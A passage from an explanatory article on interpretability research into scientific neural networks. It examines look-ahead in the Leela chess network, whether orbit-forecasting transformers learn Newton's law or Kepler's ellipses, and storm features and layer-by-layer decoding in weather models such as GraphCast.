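| Present | The activations contain the mechanism's result. | Train a probe, with an untrained network as a control. |
| Causally active | Disturbing the mechanism changes the probabilities in the output. | Swap activations or disable a link, and measure the change. |
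| Decisive | The chosen move depends on the mechanism. | Disturb the mechanism and check whether a different move takes the lead. |

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, so look-ahead is present in the forgotten puzzles too. It also causally affects the network's output. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for the test, a swap on the third move's destination caused a larger drop in the log-odds of the correct move than 95% of swaps on random squares did.

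Look-ahead does not decide the output here, because the network outputs a move other than the correct one, but it may have been decisive earlier, when the correct move was in the lead. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was active and the correct move led after layer 13. When they disabled the link in layer 12, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, against 9.8% when they disabled the head's other 4,095 links instead. Also disabling a second link, which partly backs up the first, raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a matching control.

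These percentages are minimums because the information can also travel by other routes, but in more than half of these puzzles, nobody has shown that look-ahead caused the correct move to rank first. A general preference for captures and checks might have caused it instead, as seems to have happened after layer 0 in the checkmate example. The paper's conclusion that the network computes the solution and then doesn't use it is well supported for a large minority of the puzzles and less well supported for the rest.

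Jenner and colleagues' 2024 study has a similar gap for the puzzles that Leela solves. They report how far the log-odds fell, which shows that look-ahead is active, but they don't report how often the network switched to another move.

### Steering against safe play

If look-ahead favours the right move, something else must outweigh it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which would make sense in most positions but not in puzzles that call for a sacrifice. They measured it with formulas from Stockfish 8 for concepts such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated how much a concept would change on average if someone picked moves according to that layer's probabilities:

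preference = Σ (probability of move) × (change in the concept after the move)

Suppose one move raises king safety by 20 points and another lowers it by 10. A layer that puts 75% on the first and 25% on the second has a king-safety preference of 15 − 2.5 = 12.5. In 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favored moves that make threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

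This is only a correlation between depth and caution, so the researchers followed it with an intervention. They calculated the direction *v* in the activations that most increases the output's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the other way after layer 13:

*h*′ = *h* − 0.5 × *m* × *v*

Here *h* is the activations on a square, *m* is their average size at that layer, and *v* is a vector of length 1. The researchers chose the layer, the concept and the strength of the push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The push recovered the correct solution in 71.7% of forgotten puzzles outside that set. Within the general set, it produced 519 new correct solutions and lost 129 earlier ones, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. Control pushes in 50 random directions helped much less.

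The network's choice therefore depends on caution, and changing the caution is usually enough to change the move. But this doesn't prove that caution suppressed the solution in each case. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore. And the winning line starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so almost any push towards aggressive moves might help.

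The researchers tested that alternative by measuring how closely each of 31 concepts tracks those types of move. Concepts that track them more closely tended to recover more puzzles (correlation 0.45), but three of the four safety concepts, including the one behind the 71.7%, recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts. A preference for safe play is probably a large part of the answer, though the researchers have not traced how the network implements it. They found that in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the change must happen in the final layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

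### The network and the engine

People who play against Leela normally face both the network and its search, which corrects most of these mistakes. The engine found the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could evaluate only eight positions, 97.8% with 800 positions, and 99.1% with 2,048. Explaining why the network misses a checkmate therefore does not explain how the full engine plays.

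The network learned to imitate the results of searches, so it might have missed the wins because the searches would have missed them too. Sandmann and colleagues helped to rule this out by running the search from the training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the network was failing at the task it was trained to do.

The last layer adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play, so removing it would not be a good remedy. The forgotten puzzles come from a collection of tactical problems that the researchers filtered further for difficulty, so positions where caution is a mistake are over-represented. Even among the 10,000 general puzzles, only about 450 are forgotten, judging by the published percentages. The rate of forgetting in normal games is unknown. Other Leela networks also forget puzzles, but the researchers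 ran the interventions on only one network.

To recognise a forgotten puzzle, researchers need to know its solution, which is easy in chess. Without the solution, they can still see that an earlier layer favours a different answer from the output, and measure what happens when they disable a link. They could do both with a weather model before the weather arrives, although they would not yet know which layer was right.

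## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts without the law of gravity

Nobody has a short formula for the best move in a chess position. Physicists do have one for the pull between a planet and its star, so they can compare what a network has learned about orbits with the right answer. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from a law of gravity:

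*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

*F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to forecast orbits would move beyond Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law of gravity. Newton's law already predicts these orbits, so the network is not a superhuman forecaster, but the experiment is useful because everyone agrees on what a correct explanation would be.

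### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' pull on one another. They recorded the positions of the bodies either every week or every six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word.

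The transformer forecast orbits in new systems well, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Judging by the published errors, a rule that just repeats the last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's for the next position, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

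### The inductive bias probe

Any learning system that sees only a few examples has to extrapolate somehow. Its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate from the Newtonian state, which consists of the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Their test is called an inductive bias probe, but it does not read activations as an ordinary probe does. It retrains the network and looks at the new outputs:

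1. Invent a task by choosing random weights and defining the target as a weighted sum of the state variables. Calculate the target for 100 examples from different solar systems.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Repeat with other weights until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs, and measure how similarly the copies treat each pair of inputs.
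5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The similarity of two inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ is

*I*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = −(average over tasks of [*m*(*x*ᵢ) − *m*(*x*ⱼ)]²)

where *m* is the copy fine-tuned on a given task. Suppose there are only three tasks, and the oracle's outputs are 2, 5 and 1 for one input and 2, 5 and 2 for another. The similarity is −0.33, close to the maximum of zero, because the two states are nearly the same. If the fine-tuned networks output 2, 4 and 3 for the first input and 4, 1 and 3 for the second, their similarity is −4.33. They treat two nearly identical states as very different.

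If a network extrapolated from the Newtonian state, its predictions would be similar for the same inputs as the oracle's. Instead, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The test can give a good result when a network has learned the state. Networks scored well on a much simpler problem, in which an object moves along a line with only a few positions, though their scores fell as the number of positions grew.

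### Fitting a formula to the forces

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer could predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with 1% of the true force vectors as examples. The remaining vectors point at the sun and shrink with the square of the distance, but the transformer predicted them poorly.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and looked for a formula that would summarise its predictions. This is called symbolic regression. Their program, PySR, repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and favours those that are short and fit well. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, including these two (∝ means "is proportional to"):

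| Source | Formula |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Sample 1 | *F* ∝ [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Sample 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |

The formula for sample 2 leaves out distance, and its right-hand side stays between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass. As a control, the researchers applied PySR to the predictions of a simple model that had access to the true state. PySR found Newton's law in all five samples, so the program can recover the law from predictions that follow it.

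According to the appendix of Vafa and colleagues' paper, a single fine-tuned transformer made all the predictions, and the samples are random draws from one test set. One transformer computes one function, so five incompatible formulas can't all describe it, and they are not faithful explanations of what it computes. Vafa and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas show that PySR will return a formula even when the outputs follow no simple law, and that running it again on a different sample is a useful check.

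Language models have seen Newton's law many times in training, but three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on a small version of the test. They received 450 positions of a planet and the force magnitudes at 10 of them, but were not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. To solve the problem, they only had to notice that the number multiplied by *r*² was always the same.

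### Hidden masses and retraining

Part of the force test may be impossible to pass. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but in the main simulations a planet has at most 0.2% of its star's mass, so its mass hardly affects its path. Even someone who knew Newton's law perfectly could not work out the size of the force from the planet's positions alone.

Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying two true forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both bodies move visibly and their motion reveals both masses. PySR then returned *F* ∝ *m*₁ / *e*ʳ, which omits one mass and falls much too fast with distance. Between *r* = 10 and *r* = 20, Newton's force becomes 4 times weaker, while this one becomes about 22,000 times weaker. Hidden masses therefore don't fully explain the failure.

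Another objection is that fine-tuning changes the network. After 10,000 more training steps, its outputs may reflect what it learns easily rather than what it computed when it forecast orbits. The network might have computed the acceleration when forecasting, but in a form that was hard to use for the new task.

Vafa and colleagues reply that they mean to test how a model learns, rather than what its fixed activations encode. In a thread about the paper, Vafa (2025) concedes that Newton added little for anyone who only cares about orbits, since the predictions are the same. The law's advantage is that it also explains pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. It is reasonable to expect similar breadth from a foundation model, which people train once and then adapt to many tasks. But testing for breadth doesn't show whether an explanation of the original network is faithful. To explain why that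 network put a planet in a certain place, researchers have to examine the network itself.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, froze similar transformers and trained linear probes to read a planet's acceleration from the activations. The probes' squared error was about 99% of the error from always guessing zero. One network had less than a third of another's squared error in position, but acceleration was no easier to read from its activations. A linear probe could miss an acceleration that the network encodes in a more complicated way, but the result still makes it less likely that fine-tuning destroyed a simple Newtonian representation.

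Christou and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning test, using 25 true forces per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force from 1 (exactly right) through 0 (at a right angle) to −1 (backwards). The plain transformer averaged 0.337, and the best of nine versions averaged 0.544. Even these scores can be misleading, because a prediction that always points the same way can score just as high. In a separate check on one orbit, networks trained to predict forces scored 0.373, but replacing each network's predictions with their average scored 0.388.

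### Ellipses instead of forces

Networks can recover the law of gravity with enough help. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design, trained it on orbital data, and recovered the law of gravity from it. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues tried to get a transformer to represent gravitational forces by making three changes that were more general than this.

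The first was to predict coordinates as continuous numbers. A network that predicts bins has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, which takes a lot of data when there are 7,000 bins.

The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training. A network that forecasts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into its star or flies away. By training with noise, the network learns to correct these errors. With the best noise level, the continuous version forecast 50 steps ahead more accurately than the binned version at every size of training set. Without noise, the continuous version could do worse than the binned one on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

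The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough if the star's mass is known:

**r**(*t* + 1) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − 1) + **a**(*t*) × (Δ*t*)²

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, **a** is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the star. Fitting an ellipse precisely, by contrast, takes many positions.

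Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read two sets of quantities from the activations. One set was the gravitational force and its components. The other described the ellipse: the lengths of its axes, and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is. These are the approximate R² values of the best probes:

| Positions in context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
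| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to continue an ellipse, as Kepler would have done, when its context is long, and to calculate forces when its context is short. The long-context networks also forecast more accurately, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy alone would have picked one that represented forces less precisely. The researchers chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law, but scientists looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

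Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026) concludes that the transformer studied by Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's laws rather than Newton's. The evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues probed their own networks, which predicted continuous coordinates at a single time interval. Their paper argues that sorting coordinates into bins kept the original transformer from learning a proper map of space, which makes it doubtful that this transformer represented ellipses neatly.

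As in chess, the probes show only that the information is present. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) simulated a pole balanced on a moving cart and added errors to the rule that a model used to predict the next state. The forecasts got worse, but a probe could still read the current state perfectly. To test whether a network uses its representation of the ellipse, researchers could shift the activations in the direction that represents a more elongated orbit and check whether the forecast positions follow such an orbit.

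### A different description or a wrong one

If a network does continue ellipses, it is hard to call its description of these orbits wrong. Liu's main argument is that several "world models" can account equally well for the same observations. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square Law* (2026) gives geometric proofs in both directions, from the orbits to the force and from the force to the orbits. The simulations themselves used Kepler's description. According to their appendix, Vafa and colleagues calculated each trajectory by solving Kepler's equation:

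*M* = *E* − *e* sin *E*

*M* is an angle that grows steadily with time, *e* measures how elongated the ellipse is, and *E* is an angle that determines the planet's position on it. If a network calculated positions the same way, an explanation in terms of ellipses would be faithful and correct, even without mentioning a force.

The two descriptions give different forecasts when planets pull noticeably on one another, because the orbits are then no longer exact ellipses. The simulations left out those pulls, so the descriptions make the same forecasts throughout the data, and no accuracy score on that data can distinguish them. Liu accepts that more varied tasks would, since continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion.

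Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, treat the problem more generally. They measure the difference between two candidate equations *f* and *g* only over the states that a system actually visits:

*D* = average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖² over the visited states *x*

If *D* is zero, no amount of data from those states can distinguish the equations. One of their examples is a planet on a circular orbit, whose distance from the star never changes, so gravity and a spring of the right stiffness would pull on it equally hard at every moment. If *D* is small but not zero, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/*D*. In one of their experiments, on a simplified model of the atmosphere, they gave an equation-finding method a list of possible terms that contained none of the true ones. On two of five trajectories, it still found equations that predicted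 new data essentially perfectly.

Accurate forecasts rule out some laws. A spring-like force would also produce elliptical orbits, but with the star at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus. Many of the simulated orbits are elongated enough to show the difference, so a network that assumed a spring-like force would have forecast badly. Researchers cannot tell from good forecasts which of the remaining descriptions a network uses, or whether it will stay accurate where those descriptions disagree. They need to test it on cases where they do disagree, such as two heavy planets passing close to each other. A simulator can produce these cases in seconds for orbits, and physics-based models can do something similar, though less exactly, for the weather.

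## GraphCast: storm features inside a weather model

Meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere and can recognise a hurricane on a map, so they know some of what to look for inside a weather model. Several groups have looked inside GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. GraphCast takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. The state includes temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels, at grid points a quarter of a degree apart. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Google DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

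An encoder first transfers the weather data from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe, with 512 activations at each node. In each of 16 layers, every node then updates its activations using those of the nodes it is linked to, some nearby and others far away. Finally, a decoder turns the activations back into weather data on the grid. No part of the design is specific to storms.

### Splitting activations into features

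MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used a sparse autoencoder to search GraphCast's activations for recognisable weather. The method assumes that the network represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and that only a few of them are present at any one place. It approximates the activations at a node, **v**, as a sum:

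**v** ≈ α₁**w**₁ + α₂**w**₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆**w**₄₀₉₆ + **b**, where at most 32 of the α's are not zero

Each **w** is a feature, a fixed list of 512 numbers. The α in front of it is the feature's strength at that node, and **b** is a constant.

Suppose a node has only two activations, with values (3, 4), and the list of features contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations could be written as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If the autoencoder may use only one feature, it has to use the third. If storms often produce activations in this proportion, training will tend to put such a feature on the list.

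To choose the α's, the autoencoder calculates a score for each of the 4,096 features and keeps the 32 highest. Training adjusts the features and the scoring until the sums match the activations as closely as possible. MacMillan and Ouellette trained on activations from layer 8, halfway through the network, using 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals. They also varied the length of the feature list and tried between 16 and 256 active features. More active features made the sums more accurate, but a node described by 256 features is harder to interpret than one described by 32.

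### A feature that tracks cyclones

The autoencoder numbers its features but does not name them. To find one for tropical cyclones, the general term for hurricanes and typhoons, MacMillan and Ouellette used weather maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked the storms. For each feature, they trained a probe to predict from that feature alone whether a node lay inside a cyclone. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone) with recall (the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags):

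F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose cyclones cover 80 nodes, and a probe flags 100 nodes, 40 of which lie in cyclones. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.44. Accuracy would be useless here because only about one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a probe that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. It was active in all the major ocean basins and tracked individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021. The best single neuron (one of the 512 activations) scored only 0.01, so no single neuron in GraphCast represents cyclones. This comparison favors the autoencoder, because each feature's strength depends on a weighted combination of all 512 activations. A linear probe, which can also combine them, would be a fairer baseline.

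Cyclones also gave the best results of the three phenomena MacMillan and Ouellette tried. For atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, a single neuron scored 0.30 and was competitive with the best features. For blocking, where a stationary weather system diverts others around it, no feature scored above 0.1.

Two other features rise and fall over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, though they acknowledge showing only a correlation. Sea ice grows every winter and shrinks every summer, so a feature that followed polar temperatures or the calendar would also correlate with it. Years with unusually little ice would be a better test, because a feature that followed only the calendar would not respond to them.

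As a control, they trained another autoencoder on a GraphCast network with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the input weather data has them. A seasonal cycle in a feature is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything in training. The random network's most active features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked more like weather, but they judged this by eye. Computing a cyclone F1 for the random network would give a baseline for the trained network's 0.48. Even in the trained network, some features marked the pattern of the mesh rather than anything in the atmosphere.

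A similar search in Aurora, a much larger weather model, did not isolate storms. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic averaged the model's activations over space and found that they varied mainly with the season. A linear boundary could not separate extreme storms from the rest. This is compatible with the GraphCast result, because averaging over space can hide a storm that occupies only a few points.

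### Making Hurricane Ida stronger

Feature 3243 might track cyclones without affecting the forecast. To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette started a forecast on 28 August 2021, when Ida was about to intensify into a Category 4 hurricane. At each of the 40 steps, they multiplied the feature's strength at layer 8 by 1 + γ and let the rest of the network run as usual. This amounts to

**v**′ = **v** + γ α **w**

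where α is the feature's original strength and **w** is the feature itself. If γ is 0.1, the feature becomes 10% stronger. Nodes where the feature is inactive do not change, because α is zero there. The formula also leaves intact whatever part of the activations the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

They tried values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. Larger values produced stronger winds and lower pressure at the centre, and smaller values produced a weaker storm. Ida kept roughly the same path and died down after landfall in every run except the one with γ = 0.5, which produced a physically impossible runaway storm. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

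MacMillan and Ouellette then checked whether the altered storms obeyed three physical constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hydrostatic balance | Pressure falls with height at the rate needed to support the weight of the air. |
| Conservation of mass | Air that flows into a region horizontally has to leave it vertically. |
| Gradient wind balance | Around the eye, the inward pressure force matches the outward forces on the rotating air. |

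The last one is the most specific to hurricanes:

*g* × (slope of the pressure surface) = *v*²/*r* + *f v*

Here *g* is gravitational acceleration, *v* is the wind speed around the eye, *r* is the distance from the eye and *f* is the strength of the Coriolis effect, which comes from the Earth's rotation. The slope is how quickly a surface of constant pressure rises with distance from the eye. At 50 kilometres from the eye of a storm at Ida's latitude, raising the wind speed by 10%, from 50 to 55 metres per second, requires a slope about 20% steeper. A network that scaled up wind and pressure by the same percentage would break the balance.

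For moderate values of γ, the wind and pressure around the eye changed together as the equation requires. The altered forecasts also mostly satisfied the other two constraints. Neither constraint holds exactly even in ERA5, where temperatures can depart from hydrostatic balance by about 0.1 °C.

These checks show that the altered forecasts are physically plausible, but not necessarily that the feature represents a hurricane's physics. Eight more layers follow the intervention, and they may turn almost any disturbance near a storm into a plausible storm. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, which they call "self repair", and leave it to future research. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions would help to settle it. If those pushes also produced balanced storms, the balance would come from the later layers rather than from this feature.

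In the terms of the Leela experiments, the feature is causally active, but nobody has shown that it is decisive. The strongest reduction only halved the feature. Removing it completely (γ = −1) would show whether GraphCast could still forecast Ida's intensification.

### Different autoencoders, different features

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so a second run may produce different features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on layer 8 with the same settings but different random starts. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, this time calculating F1 from the overlap between the nodes where a feature was active and the area of gale-force winds.

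The leading cyclone feature's typical F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, depending on the autoencoder. It scored 0.308 higher than the runner-up in one autoencoder, where it makes sense to speak of a single cyclone feature, but only 0.027 higher in another. Scores also varied over a storm's life. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, one autoencoder's best feature responded weakly while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.846 near the storm's peak, and faded before the storm did.

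Liu and colleagues argue that the overall organisation was nevertheless similar. In every autoencoder, several features tracked the cyclones' positions, and a smaller group also tracked the pattern of pressure around them. To measure how widely a relationship was spread, they calculated an effective number of features:

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Each *p* is one feature's share of the total score. *N* is 4 when four features have equal shares and 1 when a single feature has the whole score. For the four features that best tracked position, *N* was between 3.08 and 3.94 in all five autoencoders.

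The agreement is looser than it sounds. One autoencoder's four scores were 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, which give *N* = 3.08 even though the first score is more than twice as high as any other. For the pattern of pressure, *N* ranged from 1.16 to 2.88, so some autoencoders put most of this information in one feature and others spread it across about three.

Other research on sparse autoencoders has found the same instability. Liu and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, especially when they keep a fixed number of the highest scores, as the GraphCast autoencoders do. They also cite a somewhat reassuring result from Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), that the individual features may change while the space they span together stays much the same, as two maps can cover the same ground with differently rotated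 grids.

The design of the autoencoder matters too. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) compared a standard autoencoder with one that gives each feature its own flexible response curve, using a weather model called SONNY. The flexible design found a feature that was active over western Europe during the June 2019 heatwave, while the closest match from the standard design was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Both designs found a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. Changing individual features from the flexible design shifted SONNY's temperature forecasts by up to 3 °C in the expected regions.

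In the orbit experiment, repeated runs of a formula-finding program gave incompatible formulas for the same network. Different lists of features are less of a problem, because they can all accurately describe the same activations. But an explanation such as "Ida strengthened because feature 3243 was active" depends partly on which list the researchers obtained. Repeating the Ida experiment with the leading feature from each of the five autoencoders would show whether the effect depends on which autoencoder is used.

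Some findings are consistent across autoencoders. Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared each leading feature with the cyclone's position at the time of the input and six hours later. Through layer 7, the features matched the current position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, they matched the later position better. The pressure pattern showed the same shift from layer 9. GraphCast therefore seems to advance the storm's position as it calculates. Liu and colleagues caution that they have shown a correspondence, not that GraphCast uses these features.

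They also report that Mathai and colleagues (2026) found GraphCast features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist through the model's layers. This is more encouraging than the result of the earlier search, which looked only for the rivers' presence.

### Reading a forecast after each layer

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) decoded whole weather maps from the network's intermediate layers, much as the chess researchers read a move from every layer of Leela. They studied GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a lower-resolution model that took far less computing power to train.

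Passing activations from an early layer straight to the decoder gave maps with impossible values and visible traces of the network's internal structure. The layers represent the weather in different coordinates, and the decoder expects those of the final layer. The researchers therefore trained a "translator" for each layer:

**x**′ = *W* **x** + **b**

Here **x** is a layer's activations at one location. The matrix *W* and the constants **b** are trained to make **x**′ as close as possible to the final layer's activations. The same translator acts on each location separately, so it cannot move information between locations.

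The forecast improved with nearly every layer in all three models, but much of it was already present before the first layer. The table shows the error when the researchers skipped all the processing layers, as a share of the error from assuming the weather will not change. The last column compares the predicted changes in the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up with those in the full forecast.

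| Model | Processing layers skipped | Remaining error, most variables | Correlation with full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 16 | 30–70% | 0.82 |
| Aurora | 48 | 50–85% | 0.61 |
| ArchesWeather | 32 | 60–80% | 0.61 |

Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting. They suggest that two successive weather maps, together with the location and the time of day and year, are enough to predict how regular patterns such as large atmospheric waves and the daily cycle of temperature will continue.

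The translators may also produce part of the early forecast themselves, because training a translator to predict the final activations from the initial ones teaches it a simple forecasting rule. Fitting translators to an untrained encoder would show how much of the early forecast comes from this. Trained translators may also make the improvement across layers look smooth by hiding the kind of disagreement between layers that appeared in Leela.

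GraphCast also builds its forecast from large scales to small. The encoder and decoder alone change the pressure pattern in waves typically about 3,000 kilometres long, while the last processing layer adjusts waves of about 560 kilometres. The later adjustments are much smaller. Beylich and colleagues find this order unsurprising because most of the atmosphere's variation is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the error fastest.

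They also tested the maps for geostrophic balance. Away from the equator, the Coriolis effect nearly offsets the pressure force on large-scale winds, so they blow almost along lines of equal pressure. In GraphCast and Aurora, the unbalanced part of the wind at scales above about 1,000 kilometres was no more than about a fifth of the balanced part, from the earliest layers onward. At smaller scales, the imbalance fell by about 30% across the network's layers. The models were never given this balance as a rule, so they must have learned it from the data.

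### A proposed law for the activations

The same Munich group has suggested that AI weather models may solve physical equations other than the ones in conventional models. In the hypothesis of Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, the activations at each mesh point are the position of a particle in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Each layer moves every particle a little:

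**X**ᵢ₊₁ = **X**ᵢ + **v**ᵢ

where **X**ᵢ is the particle's position before the layer and **v**ᵢ is the change that the layer makes. This much is true of GraphCast by design. The hypothesis is that **v** always points downhill on a quantity called free energy, which depends on where all the particles are. The network would then produce a forecast by letting the particles settle towards the lowest free energy, somewhat as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

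One of the group's two kinds of evidence is the progression from large scales to small, which would follow if the particles moved fastest at first and slowed as they settled. But the simpler account from Beylich and colleagues predicts the same progression, so this evidence does not favour the hypothesis.

The other evidence is that different models represent the same places as similar. In slides for a talk, Craig and colleagues give preliminary figures for GraphCast and Aurora on a measure that is close to 1 when two networks represent the same locations as similar. The two models scored about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics, compared with 0.06 to 0.22 in earlier work on language and vision models. The agreement is substantial, but both weather models learned from ERA5, and similar training data could produce it without any new law.

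The slides describe the step to a downhill flow as "not rigorous". They also list two open questions: what the particles' coordinates mean, and how the free energy depends on them. The hypothesis is hard to test until someone answers the second question. With a formula for the free energy, anyone could calculate the changes it implies at each layer and compare them with GraphCast's.

### Storms in an artificial atmosphere

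Researchers can also learn what a model's forecasts depend on by giving it weather that never happened. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with a model called Pangu-Weather. They started from the average weather for a season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and added one local disturbance. To stop the average weather from changing by itself, they subtracted the change that Pangu-Weather would have made to it:

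**x**(*t* + 1) = *N*(**x**(*t*)) − [*N*(**x̄**) − **x̄**]

Here *N* is the model, **x** is the disturbed atmosphere and **x̄** is the average one. Without a disturbance, the formula keeps returning **x̄**, so any change must come from the disturbance.

The effects of the disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe immediately, since nothing in the training prevented that. In one experiment, they put an area of low pressure over the North Pacific but left out the winds that normally go with it. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. Over the next few hours, the wind strengthened and turned clockwise, as the Coriolis effect should make it do, and after six hours it was blowing nearly along the lines of equal pressure.

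They also placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals below the surrounding pressure did not intensify, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. When they set the humidity to zero, a low that had previously become a hurricane died away instead.

The humidity result comes from an intervention on the input, so it supports the claim that Pangu-Weather's hurricanes depend on moisture as a faithful explanation. The explanation is also correct, because real hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour. But the atmosphere is never completely dry, and a smaller reduction in humidity would tell forecasters more about ordinary cases. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies rather than running the same experiments in a physics-based model, and they describe the agreement as qualitative.

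Other tests have found unrealistic behaviour. Tiny disturbances grow much more slowly in Pangu-Weather than theory and detailed simulations predict, so the model fails to reproduce the butterfly effect. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study in which leading AI models predicted cyclone tracks well but had trouble with wind structure. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports year-long simulations with nine models, in which fine detail stayed realistic in some models, blurred away in others and grew into artefacts in the rest. Realistic behaviour in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave realistically in another.

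### Records and storms outside the training data

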